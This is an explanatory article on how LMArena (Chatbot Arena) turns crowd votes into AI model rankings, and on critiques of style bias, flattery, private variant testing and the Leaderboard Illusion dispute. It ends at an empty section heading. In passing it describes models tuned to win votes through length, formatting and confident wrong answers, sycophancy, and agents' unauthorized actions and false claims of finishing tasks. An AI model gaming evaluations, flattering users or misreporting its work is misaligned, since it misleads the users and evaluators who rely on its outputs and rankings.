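# How LMArena's founders defend crowdsourced preference rankings as a measure of AI models

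## How votes become a ranking, and what the founders say it measures

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns millions of these choices into a ranking. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley opened the site in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A company led by Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang now runs it, with the computer scientist Ion Stoica as co-founder. AI developers cite the ranking widely, but critics object that voters reward style and flattery, that large AI companies gain an advantage by testing models in private, and that a business cannot be neutral when the firms it ranks pay it. The founders' replies to all three objections depend on how they compute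 the ranking and what they believe it measures.

### From Vicuna to the Arena

In early 2023 the Berkeley group was building a chatbot called Vicuna by training Meta's Llama base model further on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. In Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a 2024 podcast interview with Angelopoulos and Chiang, Chiang recalled that the biggest difficulty was judging the result. The group could not easily show that Vicuna was better than other open models, or say how far it trailed GPT-4 and Claude, which had just appeared. So the researchers added more models to their demonstration site, first side by side under their own names and then anonymously, with a vote, so that the community, rather than Vicuna's makers, would decide which model was better.

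The launch in April and May 2023 drew attention, but traffic then fell. Angelopoulos, who joined a couple of months in to handle the statistics, told Latent Space that for a time the project "did not look promising". Chiang credited the recovery partly to luck, as competition between AI companies became intense and first place on a public leaderboard suddenly became valuable to them.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how one comparison on the site, called a battle, works. The visitor writes any prompt they like, since the site supplies none. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation until they prefer one model, and then votes for the first model, the second, a tie, or "both are bad". The names appear only after the vote. A keyword filter removes conversations that name a model or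 its maker, because those votes are no longer blind.

### The case for asking people

Most tests of AI models are static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, usually with known right answers. They are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them. Chiang and colleagues object that the questions are closed, while people use chatbots for open-ended work. They also object that the questions stay the same for years, so they can leak into the text developers use to train later models, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Their third objection is that for many complex tasks nobody can write down the right answer. Chiang's example in the podcast was an email drafted by a model, which has no answer key to score it against.

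Angelopoulos argued more generally that a generative model can produce endlessly many outputs, and nobody can label them all in advance. Someone could build an excellent test of historical facts, and fifty more for other skills, and still not cover what people ask for. He said the team saw no way to encode all of this in a fixed benchmark, though he did not call it impossible.

LMArena asks visitors to compare two answers rather than score each one because visitors share no grading standard. One person's seven out of ten may be another's five. Choosing the better answer needs no common scale, and Chiang argued that people find it easier than giving an absolute rating.

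In the same interview, Angelopoulos said that LMArena's benchmark was not uniformly better than others and measured "a different kind of performance". He said of the voters, "We represent the people that come and vote." He called them power users, while Chiang called them early adopters and said that many were developers, with 20 to 30% of the questions about coding. The 2024 paper says that users were expected to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, that prompts typed into a chat page may not resemble professional use, and that the study assessed helpfulness but overlooked safety.

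Arena's marketing is less modest. Its home page title includes the words "The Official AI Ranking", but the heading of its text leaderboard is now a narrower question about which model is best at everyday chat.

### The arithmetic of the ranking

A simple table of win percentages would be unfair, because models face different opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every competitor *m* a single strength, written ξ(m), and predicts the result of a meeting from the difference between two strengths:

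P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ(m′) − ξ(m)))

If two models have equal strengths, each has a probability of one half of winning a vote. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which amounts to a logistic regression of the votes on the models' identities. Style control adds further terms to this regression, such as the difference in length between the answers.

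The platform favours pairs of models for which another vote would add the most information. Chiang and colleagues therefore weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair, so that the scores estimate what they would be if every pair were drawn equally often. In a replay based on 213,576 past votes, estimating the win rates to a given precision took 4,400 votes with their sampling rule and 6,800 with random draws. The saving was small for estimates of the models' strengths, which took 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

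People still speak of "Arena Elo", after the chess rating that the site used at first. An Elo rating changes after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that such a running score never settles on a competitor's true strength, whereas a fit to all the votes at once does, "when such a θ∗ exists". Here θ∗ stands for the true strengths. The condition is substantial because it assumes that each model has one fixed strength.

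What survives of Elo is the scale. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, who recomputed ratings from the Arena's public log of votes, set out the conversion: 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. For a lead of Δ points, the stronger model's expected share is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A lead of 100 points thus means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

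### November 2026, worked through

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, new that week, was eighth with 1502. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the same week by the Chinese technology site IT之家, ranks Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503 points and gives margins of error of ±10 for the leader and ±9 for Fable 5.2.

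The 24-point gap gives the leader an expected share of about 53% against Fable 5.2, since 1 / (1 + 10^−0.06) = 0.534. If the two errors are independent, the gap could plausibly be between about 11 and 37 points, which corresponds to an expected share of 51.5% to 55.4%. A visitor who ran a handful of battles between these two models would not notice which one was ahead.

The leader's 53% includes ties as well as outright wins, because the ratings that Chen and colleagues computed count each tie or "both are bad" vote as half a win for both models. On a mid-November Arena leaderboard, the leader had 4,273 votes, compared with 3,309 on the version without ties, so about 23% of its votes were ties. If it tied equally often against Fable 5.2, it would win roughly 42 of every hundred battles, lose 35 and tie 23.

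The margins of error shrink as votes come in. In the IT之家 table, Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,262 votes and a margin of 10 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 84,188 votes and a margin of 3. In 2024 the founders used these intervals to assign tied ranks. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several could share first place. Arena now gives every model a unique rank by score, along with a "rank spread" from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. Fable 5.2, in seventh place, has an interval that reaches up to 1512. Two Google models have intervals wholly above that, so its best possible place is third. The worst possible place for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is also third. Arena calls two models tied if their spreads overlap, so these two are tied by that definition, although their score intervals do not touch. The score intervals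 are the better guide here, and they put Gemini 4 Carbon slightly ahead.

The Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of benchmarks, gave a different order that month. The firm's November 2026 post, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", put Claude Fable 5.2 first. The two rankings sometimes agree. Artificial Analysis (2026) had the earlier Claude Fable 5 in first place in June, and *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a chart of Arena data from the bank MUFG, shows the same model leading the Arena on 23 July.

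Much of the November difference seems to come from what people ask the models to do, and not just from the use of human judges instead of answer keys. IT之家 also reports the Arena's separate boards for web development and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Fable 5.2 led both, by only 5 points over the next model on web development but by 27.4% to 19.1% on the agent board.

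Outsiders can test Arena's ranking method but can't recompute the full leaderboard. According to the company's evaluation policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the ranking code is open, but Arena releases only a fraction of the votes. Arena describes the published package as the code behind all its leaderboards.

### Do the voters know a good answer?

The 2024 paper contains the founders' main evidence that the votes deserve trust. By January 2024, the platform had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The authors used a clustering program to sort the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, ranging from poetry to medical questions. The largest contained only 1% of the prompts. This supports the claim that the prompts are varied, at least among the people who chose to use the platform.

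They also tested whether the prompts showed differences between models. They compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topic clusters, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on prompts about programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of the time on prompts about film recommendations. The prompts therefore do separate the two models, but much more clearly on some topics than on others, so the gap between two models on the overall leaderboard depends on the mix of topics visitors ask about.

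Careless or malicious voters are another worry. Chiang and colleagues built a test that compares each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models and flags improbable patterns. They tried it on 25 users they had hand-picked for senseless input and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it correctly flagged 13 of the bad users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. They call the method effective and a first step, but "a first step" is the better description because the test missed 12 of the 25 bad users.

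To check the quality of the votes most directly, the researchers randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They asked Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, to judge the answers again, blind, and to check facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with the experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, while the two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases for one opponent and 79.4% for the other. The paper concludes that crowd votes are of decent quality and attributes the disagreement with experts mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

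Those percentages need a baseline that the paper does not give. GPT-4-Turbo was much the stronger model in both match-ups, and everyone mostly voted for it. Two people who each pick the same side four times out of five will often agree even if neither looks at the particular answers. Against Llama-2-13b the crowd chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Independent votes at those rates would coincide in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 of cases, or 74.6%. The same sum for all four pairings gives:

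| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Expert | Agreement expected from independent votes | Agreement observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 1 | 74.6% | 72.8% |
| Llama-2-13b | 2 | 73.0% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1 | 67.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2 | 70.7% | 83.1% |

Three of the four figures are above chance and one is slightly below it. Even if each is based on all 160 battles, sampling error is about 3.5 points, so only the last is far enough from its baseline to be convincing.

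The way ties were counted could change this. The paper does not include how ties entered the win rates or the agreement rates, and the calculation above assumes that every vote had a winner. If a tenth of the votes in each group were ties, each counted as half a win, and a tie agreed only with another tie, the first baseline would drop to about 66%. The observed 72.8% would then be about 7 points above it. So the headline figure is weak evidence of skill in single votes, but it does not show that the skill is absent.

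A ranking doesn't need every vote to be right, since errors in single votes can cancel out over thousands of battles. In both match-ups the crowd favored the same model as the experts, but by a smaller margin. The crowd gave the winner a win rate of 81.2% in the first, compared with the experts' 89.4% and 86.9%, and 76.3% in the second, compared with 82.5% and 89.4%. On the Elo scale, the crowd's win rates correspond to gaps of about 250 and 200 points, while the top ten models on the November 2026 board lay within 26 points of one another. Agreement on such lopsided contests tells us little about whether the crowd and the experts would agree on the order of those ten.

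### One score per model?

The Bradley-Terry fit gives each model a single strength for all voters and the whole period of the data. One 2026 study tests whether that single strength holds across people, and another tests whether it holds over time.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested whether the overall ranking matches the rankings of individual users. They used a public set of Arena conversations with 13,383 users, keeping only the 115 who had voted in at least 25 battles. They computed a ranking of up to 20 models for each user and correlated it with the overall ranking (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 66 of the 115 users were below 0.1. With Elo scores, the average was 0.43. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

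That conclusion goes further than the data support. The average user in the sample had sent 59 different prompts. With 20 models, each model appeared about six times per user, and a win rate from six battles has a standard error of around 20 percentage points. Private rankings made from so few votes would differ widely even if all 115 people had identical tastes. The paper tests its correlations against zero, but a better comparison would be with simulated voters who share one taste and cast equally few votes. The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also points to noise, because both figures come from the same people and votes, and only the formula differs. Elo limits the effect of a lucky win by moving each model in small steps from a common starting point, while a Bradley-Terry fit has no such limit.

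Even so, some of the variation is probably real. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a program on the topics and writing style of 97 users and had it predict the individual ratings of the other 18. Compared with using the average user's ratings as the prediction, its error was 35% lower for Elo scores and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry scores. The test covered only 18 people, but it suggests that a voter's topics and writing style help predict which models that voter will like. That information is lost when a single table averages all voters together.

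Voters' standards may change even when the models do not, apparently because people grow used to better AI. Chen and colleagues looked at 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that their makers had promised not to alter and models with fixed public weights, and tracked the votes on each pair from month to month. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. It rose in each of fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Controlling for the topic, language and difficulty of the prompts hardly changed the trend, and changes to the website did not explain it. The share also rose among votes by the same person, by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been.

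By contrast, among votes that picked one of the two answers as the winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). It had declined in the months after May 2023, when the study's data begin, but votes were few then and covered a small set of early models. The 2024 result favors the founders' design, because Chiang had argued that people compare more easily than they grade, and the comparisons held steady that year while the grades drifted.

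The drift can still affect the scores indirectly. The ratings that Chen and colleagues computed count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Under that rule, a growing number of such votes pulls the expected result of every pair towards 50%. The models stay in the same order, but the gaps between them narrow, so a 24-point lead may not reflect the same difference in quality from one year to another.

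## Whether voters reward length, formatting and flattery

A ranking made from votes measures quality only if voters tend to prefer the better answer. Surge AI attacked that assumption in a January 2026 essay first titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. Surge AI argues that voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds, check nothing, and click on the one that looks more impressive, so confidence counts for more than accuracy. According to Surge AI, a developer can therefore climb the ranking by making answers longer and adding bold headings, bullet points and emojis, even if the content is false.

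### The 52% figure

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In the two it describes, voters preferred answers with mistakes they could have found in a few minutes. One answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area (117 square inches against about 64). The other had Dorothy say a line from *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, but she says it when she arrives in Oz.

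The examples prove that such votes happen. The 52% disagreement rate is supposed to show how often, but it is hard to interpret. Surge AI does not explain in the main text how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew how the visitor had voted, or how it treated ties. If every battle had to have a winner, two people flipping coins would disagree half the time, so 52% would be no better than chance. If ties were allowed, the same figure could show more agreement than chance would produce. For example, if voters and judges each called three battles in ten a tie and otherwise chose at random, they would disagree about two-thirds of the time. The choice of battles matters too, since people disagree more about evenly matched answers. In the founders' 2024 check, experts disagreed with the crowd in only 17% to 27% of cases, but those contests were much more lopsided.

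Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells human-labelled data to AI developers, and the Arena's volunteers supply a competing kind of feedback for free. Sacra's business note *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* places Surge AI among the firms whose public benchmarks help to sell research, data or evaluation products. Readers made the same point in jumploops's Hacker News thread, *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. One of them also objected that LMArena asked visitors which answer best fitted their needs, and a visitor may need entertainment more than accuracy. This is a fair defence of a vote on a joke, but it doesn't justify the vote on the cake pan.

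Surge AI's essay wrongly claims that the Arena has no quality control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter, added in September 2025, that removes the votes of users with statistically anomalous patterns. In July 2025 the company had also strengthened its removal of repeated prompts, which discards around 10% of votes. These filters work against random clicking and repetition, but they don't remove the votes of sincere visitors who are impressed by a wrong answer, so the essay's main criticism still holds.

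The founders do not appear to have replied to the essay directly. They had already discussed the alternative it favours, expert-only benchmarks, in *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode that covered why such benchmarks are no longer enough. In November 2025 the company added an "Expert" leaderboard, which uses only the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. It selects for hard questions rather than expert voters, although someone who can write such a question is probably better placed than most to judge the answer.

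LMArena's founders accept that voters like long and well-formatted answers. Their main defence is that they try to subtract this effect statistically, an approach Surge AI calls "alchemy".

### How style control works

The founders set out the method, called style control, in *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by Tianle Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang for LMSYS, the Berkeley student group in which the Arena began. They wanted to distinguish models that write short, correct answers from models that are weaker on substance but write long, attractive ones. A plain Bradley-Terry fit credits a model with every vote it wins, whatever the voter's reason.

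Style control adds terms to that fit. For each battle, the analysts measure how far the two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The regression then estimates the models' strengths, β, and the weights of the style differences, γ, at the same time:

P(left answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right + γ·Z))

Here Z is the list of style differences for that battle, and γ·Z is their weighted sum. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, the length weight increases to account for the extra wins. The β values then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

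LMSYS divides each difference between two answers by their total, as (A − B)/(A + B). A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and the formula gives 0.02. The same gap between answers of 20 and 40 tokens gives 0.33. LMSYS then normalizes this number but does not define that step in its post. The usual procedure would make one unit equal to one standard deviation across all battles.

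The fitted weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong and one writes an answer one unit longer with the same formatting, the longer answer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%. That equals a 43-point advantage on the Arena's scale, more than the 26 points that separated the top ten models in November 2026. One more unit of lists raises the chance to only 50.8%, which equals about 5 points.

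In 2024, length mattered far more to voters than formatting. When the analysts left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, more than three times its value with length included. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers containing them.

The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way. These are their overall ranks in August 2024:

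| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models had shared sixth place, and two of them were small, cheap versions of larger ones. The post opens by noting that many users were puzzled to see GPT-4o-mini level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With style controlled for, the two were seven places apart. On harder prompts, the same adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini further down, from 4th to 11th, and moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up from 2nd to a tie for 1st. The leader stayed first on both lists, so style alone did not explain its position.

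### Tone and emojis

Controlling for length and formatting does not address the charge that voters reward flattery. In April 2025 the team added tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues. They counted the emojis in each answer and had a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, label the answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. They instructed the model to judge the chatbot's manner and ignore whether the subject was cheerful.

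Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of battles. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this is because some visitors asked for such answers, with prompts such as "Roast me".

The 64% is a raw win rate, so it does not separate the effect of an enthusiastic tone from the other strengths of enthusiastic models. In the regression, which holds model strength, length and formatting equal, the weights for tone are small, at 0.0285 for very positive and −0.0258 for neutral, compared with 0.2381 for length. The tone weights have the signs critics would expect, but tone seems to explain much less of the voting than length does. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued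 Claude 3.7 rose.

The weight for emojis was −0.0039, which is practically zero. This is evidence against Surge AI's claim that emojis themselves win votes, but does not quite refute it, because both regressions in the post also include tone. If emojis make an answer seem more cheerful, their effect may be included in the weight for positive tone. The post does not include a regression with emojis but no tone labels, which would help settle this.

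### From an option to the default

The founders prefer to correct votes afterwards rather than control how people cast them. Angelopoulos told Latent Space in 2024 that humans are biased in various ways and added, "It's not clear whether that's good or bad." The team therefore collects votes as they come and looks for what influenced them. Some readers want to know which model would win if all answers were equally long, he said, and others don't care, but the same data can serve both. He suggested that the method could also adjust for a model's cost or speed without changing what visitors see.

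At the time, readers had to select the style-controlled ranking themselves. Swyx, one of the podcast's hosts, had expected it to become the default. Angelopoulos said the team was considering this but was reluctant because it meant "introducing your opinion". He suggested polling the community. Swyx replied that having no opinion is also an opinion, and Chiang, according to the transcript, agreed that there was "no neutral choice here".

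Swyx had the better argument. Ranking models without style control is also a choice, because it treats whatever votes extra length attracts as deserved. The choice matters most for the default table, because it is the one most readers see and developers quote.

The company later made style control the default, but the exact date is unclear. In the sentiment post of April 2025, the "overall" ranking was still the uncontrolled one. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the Arena's data from 12 June, lists both plain and style-controlled ranks, and one xAI model is third without style control and eighth with it. The default had changed by 26 August 2025, when the company announced that its search leaderboard would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style had different effects there. This exception makes sense only if the other leaderboards used style control.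 The changelog has no entry for the switch, and Arena says it has logged every change of method since July 2025, so the switch probably came between late April and July.

Style control is still part of the ranking in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* gives it as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model, which is easy to extend. The features it controls for seem to be much the same as in 2024. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published with 140,000 conversations in July 2025, describes the data for style control as counts of tokens and markdown formatting (headers, bold text and lists). It mentions neither emojis nor tone. The team had promised to bring sentiment control to every category, but it does not appear to have become part of the default.

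Arena has since added corrections for two other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles. In these, visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their maker had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the regression, without offering readers a separate table or holding a poll. The company now routinely corrects for some biases, which is sensible but differs from the neutrality that Angelopoulos defended in 2024.

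### Does the correction isolate quality?

The length of an answer is often part of its substance, although style control treats it as style. A longer answer may cover a case that a shorter one missed. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The founders therefore call their analysis observational. They compared the answers that models happened to write, and did not vary an answer's length while keeping its content fixed.

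The regression estimates a separate strength for each model, which partly separates the effect of quality from that of length. A model that is both better and wordier than its rivals therefore does not automatically push up the weight for length. That weight depends largely on whether a given model does better against the same opponent when its answer is longer than usual. But a model's longer answers may also be more complete. In that case, the regression treats thoroughness as style and deducts too many points from models that are habitually thorough.

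An analysis of the Arena's own votes suggests that the problem is real. Liu (2026) used a program to predict the winners of 98,000 usable battles, drawn from the 140,000 conversations in the July 2025 release, from 11 features of the text that ignored its meaning. Given a random winning answer and a random losing one, the program scored the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor, but its weight fell from 0.58 to 0.14 when Liu included only battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Much of the apparent reward for length had therefore come from stronger models writing more.

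Style still predicted the winner of these close battles 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' overall win rates. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models and that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". The comparison cannot support these conclusions because Liu selected models with nearly equal win rates, which were bound to predict almost nothing. The program also did not measure whether either answer was correct or useful, and those qualities could decide far more close battles than formatting does.

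The founders wrote in 2024 that they looked forward to running randomized trials, which would be the natural way to separate the effects of style and content. For example, a trial could randomly show visitors either a long or a short version of the same answer, with the same facts in both. The sentiment post, published eight months later, still used observational data.

Like the Arena's anonymous visitors, voters on Scale AI's rival leaderboard favor longer answers. These voters are verified users, and 88.6% of them have a college degree, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its opponent won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The voters also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, and it controls for loading time as well as style. Like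 the Arena's founders, it warns that some unmeasured quality may explain these patterns.

### Confident errors and agreement

Factual error is a harder problem for the founders because counting words or headers cannot detect it. If the two answers about the cake pan had the same length, formatting and tone, all the style differences would be zero, and the regression would attribute the wrong answer's win entirely to the strength of its model. Style control can remove the advantage a wrong answer gains from being longer, but not from sounding sure.

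Experiments outside the Arena show that people do miss such errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments on several qualities, including accuracy, instead of a single verdict. This significantly improved the language models' judgments but not the crowd workers'. The result supports Surge AI's position, since it suggests that asking voters to consider accuracy would not be enough.

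The best evidence on the other side is Caoui (2025), *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, which treated each Arena vote from 2024 and 2025 as a consumer's choice between products and estimated what the voters valued. Voters tended to favour models that score well on benchmarks with known right answers, and for tests of knowledge this held across every kind of prompt. This pattern would be hard to explain if voters rewarded only what Surge AI calls "hallucination-plus-formatting". Caoui also estimated how much users gained from new models between July 2024 and July 2025, and attributed 61% of the average user's gain to more intelligent models and the rest to style.

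Parts of the same study support the critics. Voters strongly disliked tentative answers, so a model can gain votes by sounding certain even when the certainty is unjustified. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people were looking for information or practical guidance. Voters making those requests are the least likely to know the answer already, and so the least able to notice a mistake. Knowledgeable models win more votes overall, but this does not show that voters notice individual errors.

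The Arena data give less evidence that voters reward sycophancy, meaning unearned agreement or praise, than the public debate would suggest. One of Liu's 11 features was a sycophancy score, which had no significant relation to winning (p = 0.72, where a value below 0.05 would usually count as significant). This fits the small weights for tone in the founders' own regression. But a simple text feature is better at detecting compliments than agreement. If a model goes along with a visitor's false belief in a plain, neutral tone, Liu's score and the founders' tone labels may miss it. Testing for this would take battles in which the visitor is mistaken and only one of the models says so.

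Angelopoulos accepted in 2024 that votes were not the only useful signal for less subjective tasks, such as writing code. Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses other signals, such as whether users download the files, retry the request or express disapproval. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures including unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures can catch errors that a visitor would overlook, but they apply only to agent sessions. On the text leaderboard, a confident wrong answer still counts as a win if the visitor prefers it.

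## Private testing by AI companies and the dispute over "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Developers who know what voters like can train a model to produce it. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417, which Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* described as better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which testers soon found was not the version Meta had released.

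LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. It published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick model's battles and promised to add the released version and update its policy. It wrote that Meta should have made clear that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference". In the battles, the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth with style control, while the released version was 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal, and that Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ranked below older models, so 32nd place does not by itself show that Maverick is a poor model.

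LMArena blamed Meta's reading of the rules, but LMArena itself had listed the model. The policy published by LMSYS (2024) limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, and the experimental Maverick does not seem to have met that condition.

### Twenty-seven variants

At the end of the same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported how many versions Meta had tried beforehand. The study drew on 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models behind code names, the researchers ran a script that collected 5,864 battles from January to March 2025, asked the models who had trained them, and voted only for ties. Such battles don't count towards the scores, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

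*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, plus another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for images. It reports none from academic laboratories. The method is approximate because it relies on models' descriptions of themselves, and 14 code names remained unidentified. However, LMArena's reply does not dispute the figure of 27. When the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, its abstract no longer named Meta and attributed the 27 variants to "one provider".

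Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose own models compete on the leaderboard. The Logic reported that Cohere's latest model, Command A, ranked 19th at the time. "The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses this interest and explains that the project began in late 2024, when Cohere's Aya Expanse model seemed to be getting too few battles. When Cohere asked the organizers about this, it learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

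Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Both sides are partly right. The 2024 policy allowed developers to test unreleased models under anonymous labels and receive the results privately, but it did not mention testing several variants of one model. LMArena promised in the same reply to state explicitly that this was allowed, more or less conceding that it had not done so before.

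The practice had been discussed publicly, though. In the 2024 interview with Latent Space, Swyx described companies running five anonymous models and releasing the best one, and Angelopoulos discussed the statistics without denying that it happened. LMArena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Cohere had submitted at least some of these for the study, and had never tested privately before. The nine tests are good evidence that a smaller company could get access by asking, but little evidence of whether other small developers knew they could ask.

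### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it differs from the variant's true strength by chance. If the developer releases the variant with the highest score, that score will usually be too high. Singh and colleagues prove that this selection bias, also called the winner's curse, occurs whenever the scores vary at all. If F(x) is the probability that one score falls below x, the probability that all N do is F(x)^N, which is smaller, so the highest score tends to be above a typical one.

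The size of the bias depends on the number of variants and the standard error of each score. For normally distributed errors, the expected excess is the standard error multiplied by a constant that grows slowly with N:

| Equal variants tested | Constant | Excess with a standard error of 5 points | Excess with a standard error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 | 12 |
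| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

A standard error of 5 points corresponds to a margin of about ±10, which the leading model had in November 2026 after about 4,300 votes. The margin doubles with a quarter of the votes, so a model with 1,000 votes should have a standard error of roughly 10 points.

LMArena estimated the bias at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the table supports this estimate as reasonable. LMArena called such boosts minimal. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 51.6% of the time, so the boost is minimal for a visitor, but it matters for a model's place in the ranking because the top models are so close together.

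Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the Arena under different names without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is within the expected noise. The 17-point difference has a standard error of about 15, so two identical models would often differ by that much. But this noise also makes selection bias possible, because a developer who sees both scores can keep the 1069 and drop the 1052. Readers of the leaderboard then see one score with one interval and cannot tell that another copy was tested.

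LMArena had a stronger case against the paper's simulation. The revised version of May 2025 still gives the result inconsistently. In a summary box, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text, testing twenty raises it by about 50. LMArena noted that the gain depends on a variance the authors chose, not on anything measured on the Arena. By the formula above, the two gains require standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points in the variants' scores. Chance variation after 3,000 votes is only about 5 or 6 points, so most of the simulated gain must come from assumed differences in the variants' quality. The simulation therefore can't show how much luck inflates real scores.

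### Luck fades, but a better fit with the voters does not

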